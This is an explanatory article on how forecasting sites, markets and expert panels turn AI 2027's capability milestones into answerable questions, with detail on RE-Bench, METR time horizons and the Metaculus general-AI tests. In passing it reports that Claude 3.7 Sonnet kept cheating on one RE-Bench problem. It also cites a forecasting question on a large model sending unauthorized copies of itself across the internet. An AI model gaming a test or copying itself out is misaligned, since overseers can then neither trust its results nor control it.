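# Forecasting the milestones of AI 2027 with community prediction questions

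## The AI 2027 scenario and the places where its milestones are forecast

*AI 2027* forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence as a story with dates. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, research speeds up many times over, and by December machines outperform people at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) released the scenario on 3 April 2025 and invited readers to dispute it. Milestones are stated levels of AI capability or impact whose arrival people try to forecast. Forecasting websites, prediction markets and expert panels have questions on many of these milestones, so readers can compare the views of a few authors with those of several hundred other people.

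### The story and its dates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out governments and companies, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

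Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander argues that it reads like a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. He also notes that it predicted American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 rather than 2022, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander is a co-author of the new scenario and so hardly a neutral judge of the old one, and the success of one essay is weak evidence for the accuracy of a second that predicts much less familiar developments.

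AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever developer is in the lead, through a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4. The scenario uses a progress multiplier to describe how much these models speed up research. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run but excludes progress from buying more computing power. It is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

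Politics runs alongside. From mid-2026 the Chinese state gathers its AI researchers around one company, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The White House puts military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team, and by August it has a contingency plan for taking datacentres from OpenBrain's American rivals and handing them over. The authors wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives these dates for the capability milestones in the racing version:

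| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job on tasks in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
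| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

These dates belong to one storyline. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. Alexander suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of something at least as quick. The authors also consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the forecast also accounts for the AI systems' own contribution to research, and the authors think progress from a competent research engineer to a machine better than everyone at everything could be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe.

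### What counts as a superhuman coder

The later milestones depend on the first, the superhuman coder, because they follow from the speed-up it brings. The table's wording leaves room for argument about whether a given system qualifies, but *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, defines this milestone with numbers (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. On average, each agent must complete coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must also be able to handle tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

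For a company with 500 research engineers, this means 15,000 agents, each finishing in an hour what takes the best engineer 30 hours. Speed means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that writes code at a modest pace can still qualify if it makes fewer false starts. Coding includes setting up experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of a median researcher at a leading company, but their definition does not require it.

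The milestone counts as reached when the leading company has the system internally, which may be before anyone outside the company knows of it. The supplement's central estimate for the lag between internal and public models is 1.2 months. The forecast also assumes no large catastrophes, no serious supply-chain trouble and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

### Time horizon

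Part of the supplement's case rests on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Many forecasting questions now resolve using the same measurement. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein explains that it addresses a weakness of ordinary benchmarks. The tasks in one benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, so models fail nearly all of them, then within a few years pass nearly all of them, and the benchmark no longer measures progress. METR grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts a task of a few seconds and a task of a full working day on one scale.

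METR tests AI models on tasks of many different lengths. One task is to speed up a program with the help of a graphics processor. A task's length is the time it takes people who know that kind of work. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that solves almost all the one-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour ones and few of the longer ones has a 50% horizon of eight hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic took 15 minutes as their starting value for the 80% horizon in early 2025, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

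The hours in a time horizon are the hours a human needs for the task, and the model itself may need only a fraction of them. They also depend on which humans METR times. emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates this with the same graphics-processor task. METR's experts know the subject but have never seen the code, so a programmer from the team that wrote it might finish sooner, and one new to graphics processors would finish later.

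AI 2027 extrapolates from this measure to the superhuman coder. It cites METR's finding that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months from 2024 on. According to the scenario, if the doubling kept getting faster, AI systems could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

### Metaculus and its AI 2027 series

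Metaculus is a website where anyone can open an account and forecast by entering a probability or a range of dates. The site combines the entries into a single community prediction. Members stake no money, but they build a public track record and can occasionally win prizes. In January 2025, for example, the page for Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) carried a notice for a contest with the asset manager Bridgewater that offered $25,000 and possible openings at the firm.

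On 12 June 2025, ten weeks after the scenario came out, Metaculus launched a series of questions on it. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) names three themes: AI capabilities, the geopolitical race, and growing government oversight. The announcement thanks the AI Futures team for its input on the questions and invites members to propose more. Because the team wrote the scenario, its input makes the questions more likely to capture what the scenario claims, but it also gave the team some say in how its own work is tested. By 4 July 2026 the series had 16 questions.

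One of them is almost certainly Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), which opened the day before the announcement. It concerns RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that METR built to resemble the work inside AI companies. In METR's tests, the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. A score of 1.5 beats roughly 95% of human attempts, and Lifland and Jurkovic regard RE-Bench as solved at that score. The supplement forecasts that AI will reach it some time before the superhuman coder arrives.

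A probability expresses a forecaster's confidence on a scale from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who says 70% on many separate questions should be right on about seven in ten of them. When the answer is a date, the forecaster spreads 100% of probability across the possible dates. The median is the date by which half of that probability has passed, and the quartiles are the dates by which a quarter and three quarters have passed. On 11 August 2025, with 13 people taking part, the community prediction on this question gave a 25% chance of a score of 1.5 by 4 September 2026, 50% by 31 March 2027 (the median) and 75% by 22 October 2027. It left 0.9% for dates after 2029.

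Thirteen forecasters are a small sample, and another group can produce a different forecast. By February 2025, ten forecasters had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), on the original seven RE-Bench tasks, and their estimate for the end of that year was already 1.45. The two questions' rules differ, which may explain part of the gap. By 28 October 2025, the later question had 50 forecasters and a median of 30 July 2027.

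Related questions are scattered across the rest of the site, including dozens on technical benchmarks and on AI in China. Some have very few forecasters. On 5 August 2026, Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, about an OpenAI model the size of GPT-4.1, showed an estimate of 21 July 2027 from two people.

### Markets, surveys and panels

Manifold is a play-money prediction market. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability, so a share that costs 36 units and pays 100 implies 36%. A trader who is right gains play money and a better standing on the site. Users write the questions themselves, about almost anything. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection compiled for the funder Open Philanthropy, contrasts the explicit and rigorous questions that suit Metaculus with Manifold's "anything goes" attitude.

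That freedom has produced several markets close to the scenario. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*, traders on 7 February 2026 gave 32% to a longest 50% horizon of 8 to 12 hours, 36% to 12 to 16 hours and 21% to anything longer, which put the median between 12 and 16 hours. Another market lists predictions from the scenario itself. On 7 March 2026, traders there gave 70% to revenue of $45 billion in 2026 for the leading American company, 48% to AI being able to do everything that a computer science degree covers, and 9% to China nationalizing its AI research. They still gave 28% to a public model having been trained with 10^27 operations by the end of 2025, more than two months after that deadline, presumably because companies seldom publish such figures. In a third market, labeled "ACX, AI 2027 #4", Manifold traders on 25 March 2026 gave 74% to open-source AI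 staying at least a year behind proprietary AI.

Some Manifold markets take their answers from Metaculus. Manifold's *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips*, for example, uses Metaculus's answer on whether, before 2027, a Chinese company will order more than 20,000 AI chips designed and made in China. Agreement between the two sites on such a question is weak confirmation, since traders can look up the Metaculus forecast before they buy. AI Digest, a website of explainers about AI, lists medians from both sites in its *Timeline of AI forecasts* and warns against reading the months and years as exact.

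Kalshi and Polymarket sell the same kind of share for real money. If a contract costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, the buyer gains 70 cents if it does and loses 30 cents if it does not. The usual argument for trusting such markets is that anyone who thinks a price is wrong has a reason to trade against it. This incentive is weaker for distant milestones, because a bet on an event in 2030 ties up the money until then.

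The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme of the American policy research institute RAND, collects forecasts on public policy questions. Its participants compete on a leaderboard, and the scenario's authors cite Lifland's first place on the all-time list among their credentials.

AI Digest also runs a yearly survey with the AI Futures Project. The 2025 edition had 413 forecasters. The 2026 edition, open until 25 January, covered benchmark scores, company revenues, the help AI gives researchers, and public opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that each person gives a median for whichever questions they like, and the group's forecast is the median of those medians. The reward is a place on a public leaderboard. Lifland stayed anonymous on it because he decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters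 predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical respondent, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional who expects human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and fears the consequences. The group's median is therefore little guide to what economists or the general public expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), has a much broader membership. Since June 2025 it has surveyed more than 300 experts every month, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. It also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists don't place bets but write out their reasons, and the institute keeps the forecasts to determine later whose were most accurate.

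LEAP's percentages need careful reading. In one early survey, the institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid future for AI, and asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid future. Early reports gave this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. A forecaster who is nearly certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description.

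## Turning a milestone into a question that can be answered

To score a forecast, someone has to establish what happened. For the superhuman coder milestone, they would need information that companies rarely publish: how many research engineers the leading company employs, how it divides its computing budget, and how fast its agents work compared with its best engineer.

Even an insider would struggle to tell whether a company had reached the milestone, because Lifland and Jurkovic define it by what the company *could* run on 5% of its computing power. A company that spends 40% on agents, or runs only a few because it lacks work for them, might or might not qualify. The speed comparison between the agents and the company's best engineer is hypothetical too. No company has much reason to check it, since its best engineer would have to redo a representative sample of the agents' tasks in every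 specialty the company covers, taking perhaps thirty times as long as the agents did.

Question writers replace the milestone with something people can observe and judge, which is called operationalization. They write resolution criteria, the rules for which outcome counts as which answer, and usually name a resolution source, meaning the publication, dataset or person used to settle the question. For AI 2027's milestones, the usual replacements are a benchmark score, a company's statement, a revenue figure, or the question writer's judgment.

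### A benchmark score

Metaculus' question on when an AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench allows a time budget of 8 to 32 hours and closes on 31 December 2029.

Each of the seven RE-Bench problems comes with starting code that works poorly, and the aim is to improve the result as much as possible. The results come in different units, so METR converts them to a common scale. Epoch AI explains that the starting code scores 0, a human expert's solution scores 1, and the overall score is the average across problems. On one problem, for example, the starting code takes 300 seconds to run and the expert's takes 94. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cut the time to 47 seconds, which scores well above 1.

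A score of 1.5 is near the top of the scale. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged estimates of the highest achievable score on each problem, got 1.67, and chose 1.5 to make sure the threshold could be reached. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives about 1.5 to 1.8 as the highest score people could achieve in a week.

A model can divide its time budget among several attempts. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model gets 16 two-hour attempts at each problem, 32 hours in all, and on most problems the best attempt counts. A high score may therefore reflect one lucky attempt, whereas a person would have worked on a single solution all day. AI Digest also requires that the runs cost less than paying people for the work. One Claude model met that condition with a score of 0.6 from the best of 128 half-hour attempts. Those attempts add up to 64 hours,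 so a 32-hour limit on total time would have excluded the result.

Testers also choose different problems. Google DeepMind leaves out two that need internet access. Lifland and Jurkovic leave out two others, one because a model can do well on it by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. Only three problems appear in both versions. Published scores differ even for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro scores 1.13 in AI Digest's survey and 1.04 in Google DeepMind's later model card. This gap hardly matters while both scores are far below 1.5, but one this size could decide the question once scores get close. By February 2026, Google DeepMind reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

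Despite these complications, a benchmark gives forecasters a published number that others can try to reproduce, but it measures something further from the milestone. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and rarely involve parallel tasks, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Lifland and Jurkovic expect that agents scoring 1.5 will still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. To become superhuman coders, these agents must also learn to handle codebases of more than 500,000 lines, vague instructions without ready-made tests, and several projects that depend on one another, and do all of it cheaply and thirty times as fast.

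Forecasters may therefore learn little from a question with a clear answer. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how various test results would change their estimates of the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Both groups considered above-human RE-Bench scores uninformative, partly because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. Their estimates would change more if AI systems beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. In that case, the experts' median probability of the acceleration would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%.

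### A company's statement or conduct

The AI Futures Project's later milestone, the automated coder, is defined by a company's preference instead of a measurement of speed. It is an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than keep its human software engineers. Managers could probably say which they would choose without timing anyone, and outsiders can look for signs of that preference in hiring and layoffs.

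No company faces this choice, though, and companies' staffing decisions are ambiguous evidence. A company may keep engineers because customers want a person to be responsible, or dismiss them because it is short of money. A question writer who wants a definite answer has to rely on what companies announce.

AI Digest's 2025 survey had four questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. One was whether the rating for model autonomy would go from low to medium. These questions are easy to resolve because OpenAI publishes the ratings, but OpenAI also controls the scale. During the year it raised three of the ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

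Google has a threshold much closer to AI 2027's milestones. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it, citing the model's performance on RE-Bench. Anyone forecasting Google's next verdict would therefore be predicting both a benchmark score and how the company will interpret it.

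### A public economic figure

AI 2027 projects annual revenue of $45 billion for OpenBrain in 2026, and Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) lets traders bet on that figure.

The revenue rule needed two clarifications within months, even though revenue seems easier to measure than ability. In July 2025 a trader asked how the rule would apply if the leader were a division of a larger corporation. The market's creator answered that only revenue from AI services, such as Gemini subscriptions, would count, and that internal revenue reports would settle the amount. Outsiders rarely see such reports, so in that case the answer would probably rest on press estimates.

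The other clarification, in October, defined annual revenue. AI companies often quote an annualized figure, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The creator reread the scenario, consulted three chatbots, and settled on total revenue from January to December. For a fast-growing company, the choice can reverse the answer. If monthly revenue rises evenly from $1.5 billion in January to $4.5 billion in December, the year's total is $36 billion, but the annualized figure for December is $54 billion. Forecasters do not always make clear which measure they mean. Epoch AI read 33 written explanations of revenue forecasts in the 2025 survey, which asked about annualized revenue. Nine clearly used that measure, two used the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

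Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, which a benchmark cannot show. But a company could pass $45 billion in revenue by selling chat subscriptions while its engineers wrote most of its code themselves. The creator declined to add predictions that nobody could resolve accurately, giving the example of whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1 that helps with its research. That question is much more central to the scenario than revenue is.

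### A person's judgment

The scenario's website has a bar for coding ability, which in January 2027 passes the level of the best living human. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) turns this into a market that its creator will resolve on 1 February 2027. On 2 August 2025, the market stood at 40%.

Under the original rules, the answer is Yes if there is no demonstrable, economically valuable coding task that a person can do and AI cannot. A single such task is enough for a No, whether it is shown by a repeatable demonstration or by any legitimate benchmark that AI has not yet saturated.

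A trader objected that superhuman coding involves more than individual tasks, since someone also has to decide what to work on first. On that reading, the market could easily resolve Yes without the explosive progress that the scenario describes. The creator replied that the scenario compares AI with professional developers rather than with contestants in coding competitions. On 12 April 2025 an AI-written summary of this reply became part of the rules, and it changed the forecast in several ways:

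- The comparison now covers a whole job, including software design, monitoring and other technical duties. An AI that solved every coding problem but could not look after a live service might have met the original rule and would fail the new one, which makes Yes less likely.
- The AI must be able to replace any human developer in all of their technical work. Unsaturated benchmarks, the main evidence under the original rules, do not test this directly, so more depends on the creator's opinion.
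- Technical work specific to AI research no longer counts. This makes Yes more likely, but it removes the very work that defines the superhuman coder. An AI could replace every developer at a bank, fail at experiments inside an AI company, and still produce a Yes.

The trader agreed with the creator's decision but thought it differed from what the original criteria implied. Anyone who bought shares earlier had bet on a different event. The original wording remains on the page above the summary, so if an AI failed only on a coding task from AI research, the question would resolve No under one text and Yes under the other.

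When a person resolves a question by judgment, they can follow the milestone's intended meaning even if the question's wording is flawed. But traders are then partly forecasting how that person will interpret the rules.

### Fidelity and ease of resolution

The easier a question is to resolve, the further it tends to be from the milestone. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) recommends a technique that can turn a question about war between China and Taiwan into one about whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is far easier to define than "war". But a naval blockade without missiles might be a war by most people's standards, and the question would still resolve No.

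A question's title can describe a harder test than its resolution rule sets. Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* stood at 84% for "before 2027" on 9 May 2026. The rule requires only a RE-Bench score above 1.27, as reported by AI Digest. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the best human would average about 1.5, and they put the 90th percentile of human attempts at about 1.22. The 84% was therefore a forecast about beating a very good human attempt on a handful of problems. Google DeepMind had reported a score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months earlier, but that figure is rounded to two decimals, so it doesn't show whether the model exceeded the threshold.

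Question writers can match a milestone more closely by requiring several tests at once, as Metaculus does in its questions on general AI. But someone has to run each added test and publish the results, and people have to agree on them.

Some important milestones are hard to turn into questions that anyone could resolve. A collection of AI questions compiled for Open Philanthropy marks which of its top-rated questions are fit for a forecasting tournament and which nobody could resolve with reasonable effort. The tournament questions include the computing power per dollar of Nvidia's best chip and the year in which three cities have commercial driverless taxis. The unresolvable ones include how long AI takes to get from automating 15% of labour to 60%, and how likely a very large model is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. Many of the concerns raised in AI 2027 belong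 to the second group.

The compilers admit that the boundary is fairly arbitrary and propose moving it with a "resolution council", a panel trusted to give its best estimate. The council could settle many questions for which no official figure exists, such as total US government spending on AI training. It would have hardly any evidence, however, about the risk that a training run leads to human extinction, and the compilers concede that on this question it might know no more than the forecasters.

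The compilers also consider questions about when it becomes *possible* to automate a share of labour harder to resolve than questions about when it happens. The superhuman coder milestone has this difficulty because it concerns what a company could do.

A precise rule can stop serving its purpose as technology changes. To identify AI that works alone for long periods, the compilers counted tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. They set a day's work at 60,000 tokens, about what a person writing 100 words a minute produces in eight hours. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces that many in 20 minutes, so the rule, though still easy to apply, no longer measures anything like a day of independent work.

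Writers can attach a resolvable question to almost any milestone in AI 2027, but for some of the most important ones, the answer would not settle whether the milestone had been reached.

### Writing questions automatically

Careful questions take time to write, and Bosse and colleagues tested whether AI can write them. They work at FutureSearch, the forecasting company that also contributed to AI 2027's timelines supplement. Their system starts from a "seed", a text that suggests a topic. They used 2,500 seeds, mostly news articles, along with explanations of revenue forecasts for 500 large American companies. An AI agent with web access reads each seed and proposes several rough questions. Another agent then adds definitions, dates and a resolution source.

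This produced 14,073 refined questions. Other agents graded each one on quality, ambiguity, and whether software could resolve it later, and a question needed the top grade on all three to be kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 were left, about one in nine of the original set. The system wrote the questions in autumn 2025, with answers due by the end of December, and AI agents resolved them in January 2026.

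To measure the errors, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. Three needed to be annulled, meaning closed without an answer and not scored. For two of these, the source named in the question did not publish the necessary data, and for the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The software had resolved four questions wrongly, including two that it should have annulled. After a standard adjustment for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment and that the software resolves 4.9% wrongly.

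Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so the system appears to do better than human writers, but the evidence is not strong. With only 100 questions checked, the system's true annulment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. The questions also ran for less than three months, which leaves little time for a source to disappear. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

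The study is even weaker evidence for AI milestones. Its twelve topics include court cases, hurricanes and financial markets, where courts and agencies publish results on a schedule, but not AI capabilities. Its error rates also don't measure how faithful the refined questions are to the originals. The refining agent's instructions rank clarity above faithfulness and call for changing numerical thresholds where that makes the outcome more uncertain. A system could therefore do very well on both error rates while producing questions that no longer address what people wanted to know.

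### A worked example for mid-2027

Those same instructions make a good checklist for a human writer. They require a start date, a time zone, a definition of every important term, and a source that will certainly exist when the question closes. The draft below applies them to RE-Bench.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI system score 1.5 or higher on RE-Bench in a result published between 1 January and 30 June 2027? |
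| Period | From 00:00 UTC on 1 January to 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027. The date of publication decides, not the date of the test. |
| System | Any AI system counts, including one that the public cannot use. It may use tools, but nobody may help it during a run, and it may have no systematic advantage over the people METR tested. |
| Problems | The score is an average over at least five of the seven original problems, with the same system on all of them. |
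| Scale | The starting code scores 0 and METR's reference solution scores 1. The average counts as published, so 1.50 is enough and 1.49 is not. |
| Time | All attempts at one problem together take between 8 and 32 hours. METR's method for combining attempts applies. |
| Cost | A result does not count if its publisher states that the runs cost more than paying people for the same work. A result without cost figures counts. |
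| Source | A report by METR or the developer's own model card or safety report. If they give different scores for the same system, METR's prevails. |
| No result | If no qualifying result appears in the period, the answer is No. |
| Annulment | The question closes without an answer if a qualifying result appeared before 1 January 2027, or if METR withdraws the benchmark before one appears. |

Several of these clauses make the question match the milestone less closely. The publication date is easy to verify, but if a company reaches 1.5 in May and reports it in July, the question resolves No. The five-problem minimum allows results like Google DeepMind's to count, but also lets a developer leave out its two worst problems. A strict cost limit would bring the question closer to the superhuman coder, which has to be cheap as well as fast, but would exclude every developer that keeps its costs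 private.

The "No result" clause guarantees an answer, but it is the most awkward clause because a No can mean either that AI systems fell short or that nobody tested the best ones. For example, Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro's score at the end of 2025 if someone had evaluated them.

The writer should also add a background paragraph with the best score so far. Google DeepMind's 1.27 dates from February 2026, so the writer should first check for newer results. Bosse and colleagues advise setting a threshold at which a reasonable forecast falls between 30% and 70%. If the best score is already close to 1.5, raising the threshold would help little, because the estimated ceiling is not much higher. The writer would then need a harder benchmark.

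## A worked case, the Metaculus questions on general AI

The most cited community forecast about AI concerns a much vaguer milestone than a RE-Bench score, the arrival of "general AI". Metaculus has two questions on it. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one, from about 1,900. Each question resolves on four specific tests, but people often read the dates as forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

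### The weaker question

Anthony (2020) opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020, with a closing date in the year 2200. Under its first, bolder title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question has the same four tests, with a remark that they set a somewhat lower bar than a separate question about machines matching human intelligence. The title had changed to "weakly general AI" by March 2023, as a copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows.

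A single system has to pass all four tests, which the question describes as easy for a typical college-educated person.

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | Score 90% or more on a robust version, such as Winogrande, or on a comparable set where people score at least 90% |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages |
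| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |

The system must also be unified, so a developer can't meet the criteria by bundling four specialist programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the game.

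Either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers can resolve the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice settle it by majority vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the proof comes later. Forecasters can therefore reasonably put some probability on dates that have already passed. On 26 October 2026, for example, the lower quartile was 23 September, about a month earlier.

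### Which tests AI has passed

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued in March 2026 that only the Atari game was left to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Even if he is right about each test, the question requires one system to pass them all, and these are three different models. A newer model could probably match all three results, but someone would still have to demonstrate it.

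**The Turing test.** In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on this test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the contest's finals. There were four judges and four rounds of 25 minutes. In each round, each judge questioned a different pair of one person and one chatbot. A chatbot that fooled half the judges would win silver.

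According to the post, even a perfect chatbot would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges could only guess, the chatbot would fool at least two of them about 69% of the time. The criterion's word "reliably" is therefore hard to apply to a single contest of this size.

The organizers held the last Loebner Prize contest in 2019, without judges. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The weakly general AI question did not, because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody has to decide which tests are of that type. Metaculus' moderators saw in transcripts of earlier contests that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test, in which reasonably well-informed judges actively try to expose the machine.

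The best-known evidence for a pass comes from a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego. Participants chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and had to pick the person. The university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that, given the right prompts, models could pass as human as often as real people did. Traders discussing the study in Manifold's *AGI When?* noted that participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but that the chats lasted only five minutes.

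Whether this result counts as passing "the Turing test" depends on the version of the test. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that it fulfils Alan Turing's own prediction about 25 years late. That prediction assumed five minutes of questioning. Rapaport (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed at all. The result does not meet the Metaculus criterion as the moderators read it, because a Loebner judge had five times as long with each pair and knew what to look for.

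The LessWrong post argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Developers can prepare for the SAT, which covers a known syllabus, and for the Atari game, which has the same 24 rooms every time. In the Turing test, a judge who finds a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it. The machine must also hide its strengths, since knowing the exact population of Norway would make a judge suspicious. According to the post, some extra training could fix this last problem, but an off-the-shelf system would fail.

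Part of the post's argument is now out of date. In 2023 its author found that an inexperienced judge could usually spot a chatbot within two minutes, but the UC San Diego participants often failed to do so in five minutes. The point about skilled judges still holds, because a short chat with an ordinary participant doesn't test it.

The criterion may also go unmet for reasons unrelated to ability. A trader on Manifold pointed out that AI companies don't build their models to pass as human, and that nobody may bother to run a suitable test. Even for this test alone, forecasters gave only a 60% chance on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had closed to new forecasts by December 2024 with 791 participants.

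**Winograd schemas and the SAT.** A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader must infer that "it" is the trophy. Mollick's choice of GPT-3 is doubtful because that model scored well below 90% on Winogrande, but few people dispute that current models can handle such sentences.

The SAT criterion is also easy to misread. It requires a score at the 75th percentile, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016, meaning the system must score higher than three quarters of students. Blockchain.News gives GPT-4's result as "approximately 75% SAT accuracy", which would mean three quarters of the answers were correct. The system must also read the diagrams and formulas from images, so a score on typed-out questions doesn't count.

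The original rule allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that, and outsiders could hardly check the number. The limit was still in the March 2023 copy but was gone by 2026. Removing it made the test easier to pass and much easier to judge.

**Montezuma's Revenge and the unified system.** Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for AI because a player has to explore many rooms and plan ahead before earning much reward. Andy Matuschak, a researcher and software designer, thought in the GPT-4 era that a specially trained version of that model could pass the first three tests, and that the obstacle in the fourth was how long the model took to choose each move.

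Newer models can play much more complicated games if the game is paused between moves. In September 2026 an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, play through the 3D puzzle game Portal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that software paused the game while the model computed its next move, so the edited video runs about two hours. The model received the character's position as well as screenshots.

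A similar run of Montezuma's Revenge would break the Metaculus requirement to use only visual inputs, because the model would also receive position data. The pauses might be acceptable, since "the equivalent of" 100 hours could refer to the game's own clock, but "real-time play" suggests otherwise. The rules don't cover written guides, so it is unclear whether a model that has read a walkthrough has still learned the game in the intended sense.

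Metaculus has a stricter question on the same game, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), with a limit of 30 minutes instead of 100 hours. It was still open in November 2025, which is only weak evidence about whether AI could meet the 100-hour limit.

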